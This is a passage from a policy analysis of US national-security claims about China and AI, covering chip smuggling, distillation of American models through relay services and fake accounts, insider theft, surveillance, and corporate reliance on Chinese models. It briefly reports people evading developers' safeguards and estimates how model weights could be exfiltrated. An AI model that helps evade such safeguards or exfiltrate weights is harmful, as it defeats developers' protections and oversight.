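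Officials have published the least about smuggling itself. On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they would divert chips. The rule does not say that any chips were diverted, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). As of 11 November, neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia was known to face charges, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed has announced an audit of its restricted chips. If outsiders can check the count, the audit could settle much faster than testimony whether any chips are missing.

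The affair also shows how hard it is to cut off a customer. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed still imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). McGuire thinks some may have come through Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Companies can sell chips to Aivres without a licence because the controls do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

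In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was no evidence of chips being diverted. In November 2026 he briefly lost his job over an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, who had run Megaspeed and whom some officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that on 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law.

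Huang's defence of Megaspeed had also become more cautious. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, compares his written statements to the House and the Senate. Huang told the House that, "to the best of my knowledge", Megaspeed had not sent chips on to China. Two days later he told the Senate only that he "did not believe" it was doing so. Proof of smuggling would contradict the House statement more directly than the Senate one.

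The senators said little about how the chips might be used in China. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the chairman, Tim Scott, opened by saying that national security "was jeopardized" and that losing the AI race was not an option. Elizabeth Warren was a little more specific, saying that no American wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. Fifteen security and AI specialists who asked for a criminal investigation of Nvidia described the danger in a single sentence, saying that smuggled hardware could help China develop AI and deploy it "to boost its military capabilities and international influence" (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026).

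McGuire thinks the most important unanswered question is how many chips were diverted, because the answer would show how much damage the diversion did. The number would give only an upper limit on the damage, since ten thousand chips used to recommend videos may do less harm than a hundred used in a weapons laboratory.

### Rented chips

Renting chips abroad is simpler. A Chinese company signs a contract with a foreign data centre, sends its data there over the internet, trains a model and downloads the weights. The Select Committee describes a data-centre expansion in Malaysia worth more than $2.5 billion, in which ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly gained access to about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a company called Aolani Cloud. Aolani's hardware had previously been worth about $100 million.

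The committee discusses such deals under "What China Can Buy" rather than "What China Must Steal". That heading was correct in spring 2026, when the law permitted the deals. A front company changes which heading is correct only if it hides a legally relevant fact, such as a Chinese parent.

### Copying models through fraudulent accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. Chinese users get around this through relay services, which send customers' questions through many accounts. The developer sees thousands of apparently unrelated users, and if it closes one account, the relay switches to another. One service, CloseAI, includes a "ban cost" in its prices and advertises model distillation as a use. The committee acknowledges that it has not confirmed whether developers had attributed abuse to particular services.

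American developers published their figures in February 2026, and the committee collected them:

- Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running campaigns with over 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, few enough to resemble a busy customer.
- Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning. It said that such attacks were not limited to China.
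- OpenAI gave no total, but said that most of the hostile distillation it observed appeared to come from China.

The developers produced these figures about their own competitors, using account records that no one else can inspect. Outsiders therefore cannot check the figures, but they also have no better evidence.

Whether distillation is theft is also disputed. Creating accounts under false names may be fraud, and using a model's answers to train a competitor breaks the developer's terms of service. But the US Copyright Office does not treat purely machine-written text as anyone's property, and American developers trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. The Select Committee admits that it uses "steal" broadly, to include conduct the law does not clearly forbid. It wants Congress to define hostile distillation as a controlled technology transfer and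 treat it as industrial espionage.

### How much do Chinese models owe to copying?

The Select Committee says China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without foreign equipment, rented chips, imported chips, and stolen model capabilities. This claim combines four kinds of help, so it doesn't show how much distillation contributes.

DeepSeek's research shows how powerful distillation can be. In January 2025 the company trained small existing models on about 800,000 examples written by its large reasoning model, R1. One of them, with seven billion parameters, then solved 55.5% of the problems in a hard school mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported are twenty times the number of examples DeepSeek used, although a developer would discard many of them.

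DeepSeek denies that it made R1 this way. Its researchers wrote in *Nature* in September 2025 that R1 learned to reason mainly by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained text written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI told the Select Committee that R1's reasoning and phrasing resembled that of its own models, and that DeepSeek employees had evaded its safeguards to extract reasoning. The resemblance is weak evidence, since a model could pick up those phrases from the web, but the alleged evasion is stronger evidence if OpenAI's records support it. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, compared with 13 million to MiniMax.

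Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is a useful test of the claim that Chinese laboratories mostly copy. It built complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so Zhipu had little chance to distil it. Zhipu could have distilled weaker American models and then improved on them through the practice in controlled environments that it described. Chinese researchers have also published methods that American developers use, including a cheaper way to train models by trial and error.

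Distillation probably helps Chinese laboratories catch up faster but doesn't explain everything they can do. A developer could measure the effect by training the same base model with and without a competitor's answers, but nobody has published such a comparison for a leading Chinese model. If copying saves a laboratory ten months, blocking fake accounts may be worth more than another chip rule, but if it saves three weeks, the effort would be more useful elsewhere.

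### Insiders and stolen weights

The best-proven case of theft involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Starting in 2022, he copied confidential documents into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. During this time he was also chief technology officer of a Chinese AI start-up. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he appeared to be at work.

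In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, in a case involving more than 1,000 files. The Select Committee calls it the first US conviction for AI-related economic espionage. His lawyers had argued that the documents were not secret because thousands of Google employees could open them.

To convict Ding of economic espionage, the jury had to find that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that anyone in China had built anything with the files. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to make thousands of processors work as one machine. They could save a competitor years of engineering, but it would still need the processors.

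A thief who took a model's weights would have a finished product that the developer could not monitor or switch off. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, fill one terabyte. They would fit on a cheap portable drive, and a hacker could send them over an ordinary office connection of 100 megabits a second in about 22 hours. Developers therefore limit who can access the machines that hold the weights and how much data can leave those machines.

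Theft of model weights is probably the most dangerous form of theft, and it also has the least public evidence. The committee's list of thefts includes no cases of it. That may mean defences have worked so far, or that victims have not noticed or have kept quiet.

### From the theft to the danger

*Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* gives no exact date in its text, but its newest source is from 10 April 2026, seven months before BIS restricted remote access. The report describes in detail how Chinese companies acquire technology, with eight findings and a recommendation for each, but says much less about the consequences. The committee says early on that Beijing wants to control AI technology partly to strengthen its military. The report links theft to military use mainly in one sentence, which states that the capabilities taken are "systematically absorbed" into military, intelligence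 and public security programmes under military-civil fusion.

The footnote to that sentence cites the Jamestown Foundation's study of how the PLA and police use DeepSeek, but "systematically" is stronger than the study supports. The study found PLA institutions divided about how useful DeepSeek's models are, and it does not show that the PLA or police depend on the parts of those models that came from American ones.

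The committee also argues that the Chinese state can see every prompt and answer that passes through the relay services, because two state-owned telecommunications companies carry the traffic. Such traffic is normally encrypted, so a network company can see where it goes but not what it contains. The relay operators can read it, though, and Chinese law may require them to hand it over.

The report gives a better example of military use near the end, in a discussion of penalties. Cadence, an American company that makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for unlawful exports to China's National University of Defense Technology. The university belongs to the PLA, so nobody has to infer a military recipient from military-civil fusion. But Cadence sold the software, so this was not theft by China.

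A report that only described how theft happens would not need to explain why theft is harmful, but this one also recommends prohibiting Chinese entities in general from using controlled chips through the cloud, whatever they use them for. Congress needs to know how much harm theft leads to in order to judge whether the prohibition is worth the lost business.

Congress also needs to know what China could get without stealing. The committee cites reports from January 2026 that more than 400,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips could lawfully reach leading Chinese companies under the relaxed licensing policy. Those sales would make several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips less important, even though Blackwells are better. The committee's position is consistent, since it wants to restrict the lawful sales too.

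### The China Initiative

Measures against theft can harm people who have stolen nothing. At a Select Committee hearing in June 2026, David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that stolen secrets had been "instrumental in propelling" China's economic and military rise. John Yang, president of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some witnesses and lawmakers accepted the need to stop spying but warned that broad measures against students and researchers of Chinese descent would make the United States less secure.

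In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 of its cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90% of the 148 defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges of economic espionage, and courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants. The conviction figure is a little unfair to the prosecutors, because some defendants were in China and beyond their reach. But many of the cases against academics were about failing to disclose Chinese affiliations on grant forms. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later.

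The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official responsible, said he had found no sign that prosecutors were biased, but that grouping the cases under China's name had created a harmful perception of bias. Defenders of tough enforcement reply that the spying was real. In one of the programme's cases, Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, was convicted of trying to steal jet engine secrets and sentenced to 20 years in prison.

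Ding's conviction shows that insiders do steal AI secrets for Chinese companies, but also that prosecutors can win such a case without a programme like the China Initiative, which ended two years before they charged him.

The United States also risks losing talent. In a survey of about 1,300 US-based scientists of Chinese descent, published by Xie and colleagues in 2023, around six in ten had thought about leaving the country. An AI researcher who moves to Beijing out of fear lawfully takes along years of experience, which may be more valuable than a large number of stolen files.

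### The seven questions

For theft, the losses to companies and the danger to national security need separate answers.

| Question | Losses to American companies | Danger to national security |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts, and why? | Smugglers, for profit; insiders and Chinese laboratories, to catch up | Usually "China" or the PLA, as a later user |
| With what AI capability? | Reasoning copied from American models; designs for AI supercomputers | Rarely stated |
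| By what steps? | Clear for distillation and for Ding | From theft to military use by way of military-civil fusion, without detail |
| Whom does it harm, and how badly? | Model developers and Google; no estimate, and Nvidia is paid for smuggled chips | No victim named |
| By when? | Since at least 2022 | No date |
| On what evidence? | A jury verdict; the developers' own figures | PLA tenders for DeepSeek; Cadence's sales to a military university |
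| What difference does the policy make? | Closing accounts raises the price of copying; unmeasured | Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates the effect on China's computing power, but not on any harm |
| Grade | Partly specified | Asserted |

Officials could answer the security questions better for a particular theft. Suppose hackers from the PLA's Cyberspace Force took the weights of Mythos 5, which is very good at finding flaws in software. Officials would then know who had the model, what it could do and what the likely targets were, and utilities could start looking for intruders that day. The phrase "China is stealing our AI" does not distinguish that case from the hospital in Wuhan.

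## Surveillance, repression and influence over what people read

American officials sometimes cite surveillance as a reason for export controls, as they did in the 2022 chip rule. This surveillance mostly harms Chinese people, whereas a blackout or a lost war would harm Americans or their allies. People outside China may also be harmed. Some foreign governments use Chinese systems to watch their own citizens, the CCP harasses critics who have moved abroad, and Americans use Chinese chatbots that collect their data and avoid certain subjects.

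### People in China

The best-documented abuses took place in Xinjiang, a region in China's far west. From 2017 the authorities detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps without trial. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. The Chinese government says the camps were vocational training centres.

Police in Xinjiang used a database that combined records from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits to flag people as suspicious. According to an internal bulletin leaked to journalists in 2019, the database flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and arrested another 706. Few other accounts of harm from software both link its output to detentions and give the number of people detained.

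The software was fairly crude, however. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app in 2019 and found that it flagged people as suspicious for using too much electricity or having WhatsApp on their phones. Anthropic writes that technology enabled repression in Xinjiang "at a scale that humans alone could not achieve". That may be true, but the repression also required a great many people. Officials typed in much of the app's information themselves, and the region advertised more than 90,000 police and security jobs in a year.

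In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition reduces protest across China. They matched nearly three million government contracts with a list of 7,837 facial-recognition companies and found about 28,000 purchases by police and other security agencies. They then compared these purchases with 9,267 incidents of unrest that news media reported between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

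It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. The economists instead worked out which weather conditions made unrest more likely, especially on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, and found that the same conditions had less effect where police already owned more AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of the weather by a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. AI that hospitals, schools and banks had bought made no clear difference, so the explanation is probably not just that richer or better-run places have fewer protests.

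The estimate of a quarter is rather imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the calculation it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The economists also counted demands and threats as unrest, and these outnumbered protests by about three to one. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

Their data end before language models became useful to police and censors. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that AI now does much of China's online censorship and can delete a banned post within seconds. Companies still hire people to catch satire, coded speech and posts in Uyghur or Tibetan. The government is paying for models that understand minority languages, because commercial developers see little profit in them.

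Courts and prosecutors also use language models. A system in Shanghai recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek, and a prosecutor who disagrees has to write an explanation and send a form to a superior. Defendants in political cases already had little chance of acquittal, and Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI increases the existing dangers in Chinese justice but does not add new kinds.

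Police also want to predict trouble. In Yunnan province, they use DeepSeek to model public safety risks from past incidents and population movements, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026), a Financial Times investigation, describes cameras that raise an alarm when a crowd forms or someone lingers on a bridge. Officers can also find footage by typing a description, such as "a woman wearing a red hat". Although some of these tools save lives, they would all help police find the organiser of a protest.

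The effectiveness of the newer systems is less clear, since much of the information comes from companies selling them. The New York Times article *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* reports an executive at iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, as saying that its software could infer when a caller was discussing a crime indirectly. Nobody has yet studied the effect of language models on unrest the way Beraja and colleagues studied facial recognition.

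### People in countries that buy Chinese systems

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), by the same four economists, covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI, mainly facial recognition, from 2008 to 2021. Chinese companies made 250 of these deals, a small lead over the 215 made by American companies. About half of China's deals were with autocracies and weak democracies, while American companies sold mainly to mature democracies.

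These governments were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. If unrest rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a purchase that year rose by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. The economists found no such pattern for American surveillance AI, for other advanced Chinese technology, or for mature democracies buying from China.

Autocracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest went on to hold less fair elections, but the economists think the purchases and the less fair elections may both have resulted from the government's decision to tighten control. They largely accept that a president who orders cameras during a wave of protests has already decided to crack down, and might have managed it with informers and police force. They saw a similar, though less certain, decline in election fairness where autocracies had bought from American companies.

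Among these countries, only one of the 21 that bought the most Chinese AI during unrest later became a democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. If the purchases made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in nine. The gap is some reason to worry about the exports, but it does not show that they keep autocrats in power.

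China also sells censorship equipment to other governments. A 2025 leak from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, showed that it had supplied the governments of Myanmar, Pakistan and other countries with a commercial version of the "Great Firewall", which filters China's internet. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *China’s Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) uses the leak to argue for stricter American export controls. But the Great Firewall is more than twenty years old, and basic filtering does not need advanced AI chips, so controls would do more against the predictive systems that the institute fears will come next.

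*Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, a version of the trade study for the Brookings Institution, proposes regulating the trade as one that harms people outside the deal, much as governments regulate pollution. Such rules would apply to American and European sellers as well as Chinese ones.

### Critics and emigrants abroad

These harms threaten fewer people, but some of those people live in the United States, so protecting them is clearly the American government's responsibility. In 2023 American prosecutors charged 34 Chinese police officers with using fake social media accounts to harass dissidents in the United States and elsewhere.

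AI makes this sort of harassment easier and more vicious. Laura Harth, of the human rights group Safeguard Defenders, has been targeted with AI-generated pornographic images. The *Digital Rights Report* (2026) from the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC) says Harth blames Spamouflage, a propaganda network linked to China's public security system. Ryan and colleagues add that China wants to use its minority-language models to monitor Uyghurs, Tibetans and others abroad.

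Chip controls offer these people little protection, because anyone can make a fake image on a good gaming computer. They need police who take their complaints seriously and social media companies that remove the accounts harassing them. X's automated system flagged no violation in the posts harassing another target mentioned by HRIC, and the company suspended the account only after *The Guardian* asked about it.

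### Users in the United States

DeepSeek's own app sends every question a user asks to a company that stores its data in China, where the law requires organisations to assist the intelligence services. South Korea's privacy regulator found in 2025 that DeepSeek had passed users' prompts to a company owned by ByteDance without their consent. An intelligence officer could learn from such prompts that an American official has debts or an illness, for example. There seems to be no public case of Chinese spies using chatbot data against an American, though it is easy to imagine how they could.

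Banning the DeepSeek app from government devices is a sensible response to this danger, which does not arise when an American company runs DeepSeek's published weights on its own servers.

The other concern, political bias, does come with the weights. Chinese law requires it by forbidding outputs that "harm the national image", and a national standard described by Ryan and colleagues tells developers to test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. According to HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 avoided the question when HRIC asked what happened in China on 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre.

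In September 2025 tests by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, DeepSeek's V3.1 model repeated misleading CCP claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for American models, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports. CAISI later found a similar gap in an earlier Kimi model, which matched about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese but 7% in English, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. Chinese speakers in America who use these models in Chinese are therefore likely to see more propaganda than people who use them in English.

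These tests used politically sensitive questions, while most people ask chatbots about things like recipes or computer code. But the bias can also appear where users don't expect it. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, an experiment by CEIAS, a European institute for Asian studies, asked models about human rights, opposition parties and minorities in countries other than China. On sensitive topics, Kimi switched to CCP messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, sometimes without mentioning the country they were asked about.

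Researchers disagree about how easily American developers can remove the bias. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model whose answers denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, and a second model, distilled from the first, whose answers acknowledged it. But the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. Both findings may be right, because a distilled model can start from a different base model that contains information about the camps, while a developer who adapts DeepSeek's own weights has to remove the bias already in them. The American company Perplexity did this with one DeepSeek model in 2025, using about 40,000 prompts, but a small business might not make the effort.

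NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists censorship among the shortcomings that may endanger consumers and national security. It measures what the models answer, but not what readers then believe. Slanted answers about Taiwan would endanger the United States only if many Americans read them, believed them and acted on them, perhaps by voting for someone who would not defend the island. An experimenter could test whether readers believe such answers by giving some people a Chinese model for a month and others an American one, then asking both groups about Taiwan.

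### Could AI make repression permanent?

Dictators depend on other people to enforce their rule. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people and had well over 100,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Even so, when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the security forces let them pass, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later. In China that year, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing, but the government court-martialled him and found other commanders who would.

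Anthropic argues that powerful AI may free authoritarian governments from depending on people's cooperation. Software would monitor messages and streets and identify organisers, and machines might eventually make the arrests. These systems wouldn't refuse orders out of conscience or because a relative was in the crowd. If the government no longer needed its people's cooperation, they might never be able to remove it. Leaving a billion people without any prospect of political freedom would be an enormous harm, even if no American suffered.

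There is some evidence for this. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and that a larger share of those hires were desk workers. The Shanghai system for prosecutors is also suggestive, because it uses software to control officials, and prosecutors who are lenient now have to leave a written record.

So far, AI has mostly replaced people who carry out surveillance, while police officers still make the arrests and guards still run the prisons. A government that replaced the police and guards with robots would depend on the engineers who maintained the robots and the officers who commanded them. AI could perhaps replace most of those people too, but no existing system is close to doing so.

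Dictators are in more danger from insiders than from protesters. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that, of 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, insiders removed 68% and popular uprisings 11%. Surveillance can help a leader catch plotters, but it also puts whoever runs the system in an excellent position to plot. Leaders also die, and their successors may want something different, as Mikhail Gorbachev did.

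The argument is therefore only partly specified. It includes a final harm and the steps that lead to it, but no date by which machines could replace people in using force. The claim that AI would make autocracy permanent is also much harder to support than the claim that it would make autocracy last longer. The argument applies to any government with sufficiently capable AI, so it is a reason to worry about autocracy in other countries too. Whether such a government could then dominate the rest of the world is a separate question.

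### Would chip limits reduce surveillance?

Chinese police do not need many advanced chips for the upgrades Olcott describes. One town in Sichuan budgeted 900,000 yuan (about $132,000) for 175 cameras with software that detects abnormal behaviour, or roughly $760 per camera. The cameras process video themselves, and Hikvision, the largest manufacturer, reportedly buys the chips for them from a Shanghai company. Some police forces keep their old cameras and add small local computers instead. BIS's limits apply to far more powerful chips.

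Language models need more computing power, but perhaps not enough for the controls to matter. Suppose a billion people each write 50 messages a day, and each message contains 30 tokens (word fragments). That makes 1.5 trillion tokens a day. If an Nvidia H100 running a small model can process 10,000 tokens a second, about 1,700 of these chips could process all the messages. A model that needed fifty times as much computing power would take about 87,000 chips. But the police could run the small model on every message and pass only the most suspicious 1% to the large one, which would then need fewer than 900 chips.

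These are rough assumptions, and an AI that investigated each suspect for hours would use far more chips. But China can already obtain chips in much larger numbers, and the police, like the PLA, could get priority in a shortage. Chip limits are therefore unlikely to stop the kind of surveillance that already exists, though they might delay better Chinese models and the better surveillance those models would allow.

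If the policy is meant to help people in China, the harm it does them also matters, for example when a chip shortage slows a hospital's research or a student's translation software. The US government also has more direct ways to help, such as granting asylum to Uyghurs and funding software that gets around the Great Firewall.

### Complicity and the spread of authoritarian methods

An American company may be wrong to supply Chinese police with chips even if chip limits would not prevent a single arrest. In 2020 *The New York Times* reported that Intel and Nvidia chips powered a supercomputing centre in Xinjiang's capital that the authorities used for surveillance. Many people would want their country to refuse such a sale even if the police could buy the same machine elsewhere. The formula for a policy's expected benefit leaves out this objection because it counts only changes in the outcome.

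Concern about complicity justifies narrower measures than the current controls. It supports refusing sales to the police and their suppliers, as BIS did in October 2019 when it put Hikvision, iFlytek and Xinjiang's police on the Entity List over abuses in the region. But it gives little reason to keep chips from a Chinese weather forecasting company. Supporters of broader controls can fairly answer that nobody outside China can check where a chip ends up. The strength of that answer depends on how often civilian buyers pass chips to the police.

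The spread of authoritarian methods is a more strategic concern. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee on behalf of Anthropic that the country leading in AI will influence whether the technology favours democratic or repressive government around the world. The United States has an interest in this because its closest allies are democracies. But Chhabra did not explain how the leading country's values would reach other countries. Chatbots can give answers that follow a political line, as the tests of DeepSeek and Kimi show. The effect of surveillance cameras depends more on the buyer. Beraja and colleagues found no consistent decline in the quality of elections in mature democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI, perhaps because courts and newspapers there limit what the police can do with it.

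### The seven questions

| Question | People in China | People in buyer countries | Critics abroad | Users in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts, and why? | Police and censors, to prevent dissent | Local governments, to keep power; Chinese companies, for profit | Chinese security agencies, to silence critics | Developers obeying Chinese law; possibly intelligence agencies |
| With what AI capability? | Facial recognition; language models that read messages and case files | Facial recognition and internet filtering | Fake images; monitoring of minority languages | Chatbots that avoid or slant political subjects |
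| By what steps? | Clear from flag to detention in Xinjiang | Clear up to the purchase; the effect on repression is uncertain | Clear | Clear up to a stored prompt or a slanted answer |
| Whom does it harm, and how badly? | Perhaps a million or more detained in Xinjiang; AI's share unknown | Protesters and opposition parties; no estimate | Individual activists; no total | No known victim of data misuse; no measured change in beliefs |
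| By when? | Since 2017; no date for permanent repression | Since at least 2008 | Already happening | Data collection and bias since at least 2025; no date for further harm |
| On what evidence? | Leaked police records; contracts and unrest data | 1,636 trade deals | Indictments and victims' accounts | US government tests; a South Korean inquiry |
| What difference does American policy make? | Chip limits: probably little for cameras, unmeasured for language models | Little, if other sellers step in | Prosecution may help; chip limits hardly at all | App bans protect data; bias remains in downloaded models unless developers remove it |
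| Grade | Partly specified | Partly specified | Partly specified | Asserted |

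## Economic competition and dependence on Chinese models

Americans may have used a Chinese model through an American company's service. Airbnb, for example, runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. People who call such use a security threat could mean that American developers may be losing sales to Chinese ones, that the United States may be losing the economic strength that its power rests on, or that American companies may come to depend on models that Beijing could alter, withdraw or exploit.

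### Lost sales

Chinese models attract customers because they are cheap and nearly as good as American ones. According to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026), they offer 90% of the capabilities of an American model at lower prices. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* reports that in early 2025 DeepSeek charged roughly 4% of what OpenAI charged for a comparable model.

Suppose a delivery company stops paying an American developer $1 million a year and switches to a free Chinese model that costs $200,000 a year to run. The delivery company saves $800,000 a year. The developer loses $1 million in revenue but less than that in profit, because it no longer pays for the computing. The country as a whole may therefore come out ahead, even though the developer's shareholders lose money. This is ordinary competition, and the developer would lose just as much if the cheaper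 model came from France.

Competition from Chinese models harms US security only if it has some further effect, such as reducing American developers' revenue so much that they cut research on which the armed forces or network defenders rely. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much revenue they would have to lose before doing so. Uren predicted that Washington would put more Chinese companies on the Entity List to protect investment in American models, which is a commercial aim, and did not link that aim to security.

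Another possible harm is predatory pricing, in which the Chinese state covers its companies' losses until American rivals give up, and the surviving companies then raise prices. The chairmen of the two House committees that investigated Chinese models say that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing. Losses alone don't prove a predatory plan, since OpenAI also lost billions of dollars of its investors' money in 2024. Such a plan would also work badly with open weights, because a Chinese company that raised its prices would have to compete with the models it had already released for free.

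### What the House committees found

The Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP published their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November 2026. Over seven months they obtained documents and briefings from three companies, read internal evaluation records, received classified briefings, and held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry representatives and academics. They call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", so the cases show how American businesses use Chinese models but not how many do.

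- Airbnb also uses a Qwen model to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- Anysphere makes Cursor, a popular tool for programmers. It built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot, which became public only when an independent developer recognised it.
- DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families in a way it considers "non-trivial", meaning that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It could take up to six months to replace one model that is embedded in a larger system, but could drop most of the others almost immediately.

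DoorDash's threshold is low. Twenty-five families at the minimum cost come to $125,000, and the company's annual revenue is more than $10 billion. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), based on roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, found no allegation there that any of the three had broken the law, and sets out the five main findings:

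1. American businesses use Chinese open-weight models widely, but the use is hard to track because a download requires no contract. Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models.
2. Companies choose them for their price, their adaptability and their near-frontier performance. In the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.
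3. Much of the apparent Chinese progress comes from distilling American models. American firms also reportedly sell Chinese laboratories about $500 million worth of training data a year.
4. Beijing deliberately uses open weights, state support and low prices to increase dependence on Chinese models.
5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, at hacking among other things, and ordinary tests may miss some of their behaviour.

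The fourth finding is about intent, and the evidence for it is mixed. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", which any government might want for its industry. Researchers at a state academy more bluntly described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The House Homeland Security Committee quotes both, but the researchers' description doesn't prove that the government has adopted this strategy. Developers also have commercial reasons for giving models away, such as attracting users to paid services, although Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says it is uncertain whether these business models will last.

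When the investigation began in April, the chairmen said in a statement from the House Select Committee on the CCP that Airbnb's and Anysphere's choices "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day". None of the three companies runs a power grid or a water system. Anysphere has the closest link to one, because engineers at a utility might write software with its coding tool, Cursor.

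The committees' 12 recommendations are more measured than that statement. The committees want the government to support American open-weight models, test Chinese ones systematically, and promote an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. Federal agencies and contractors could use a Chinese model for government work only under a narrow waiver, and operators of critical infrastructure could not use one for high-risk functions. Under these recommendations, Airbnb could presumably keep its assistant. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

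Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times called the investigation political and warned that it would raise American companies' costs. They are probably right about the costs. The best reason to intervene anyway comes from cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery, who says in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) that companies and utilities will always ignore security to get a lower price. A utility that buys a risky model keeps the savings, while its customers would suffer much of the harm from a blackout.

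### Other measures of use

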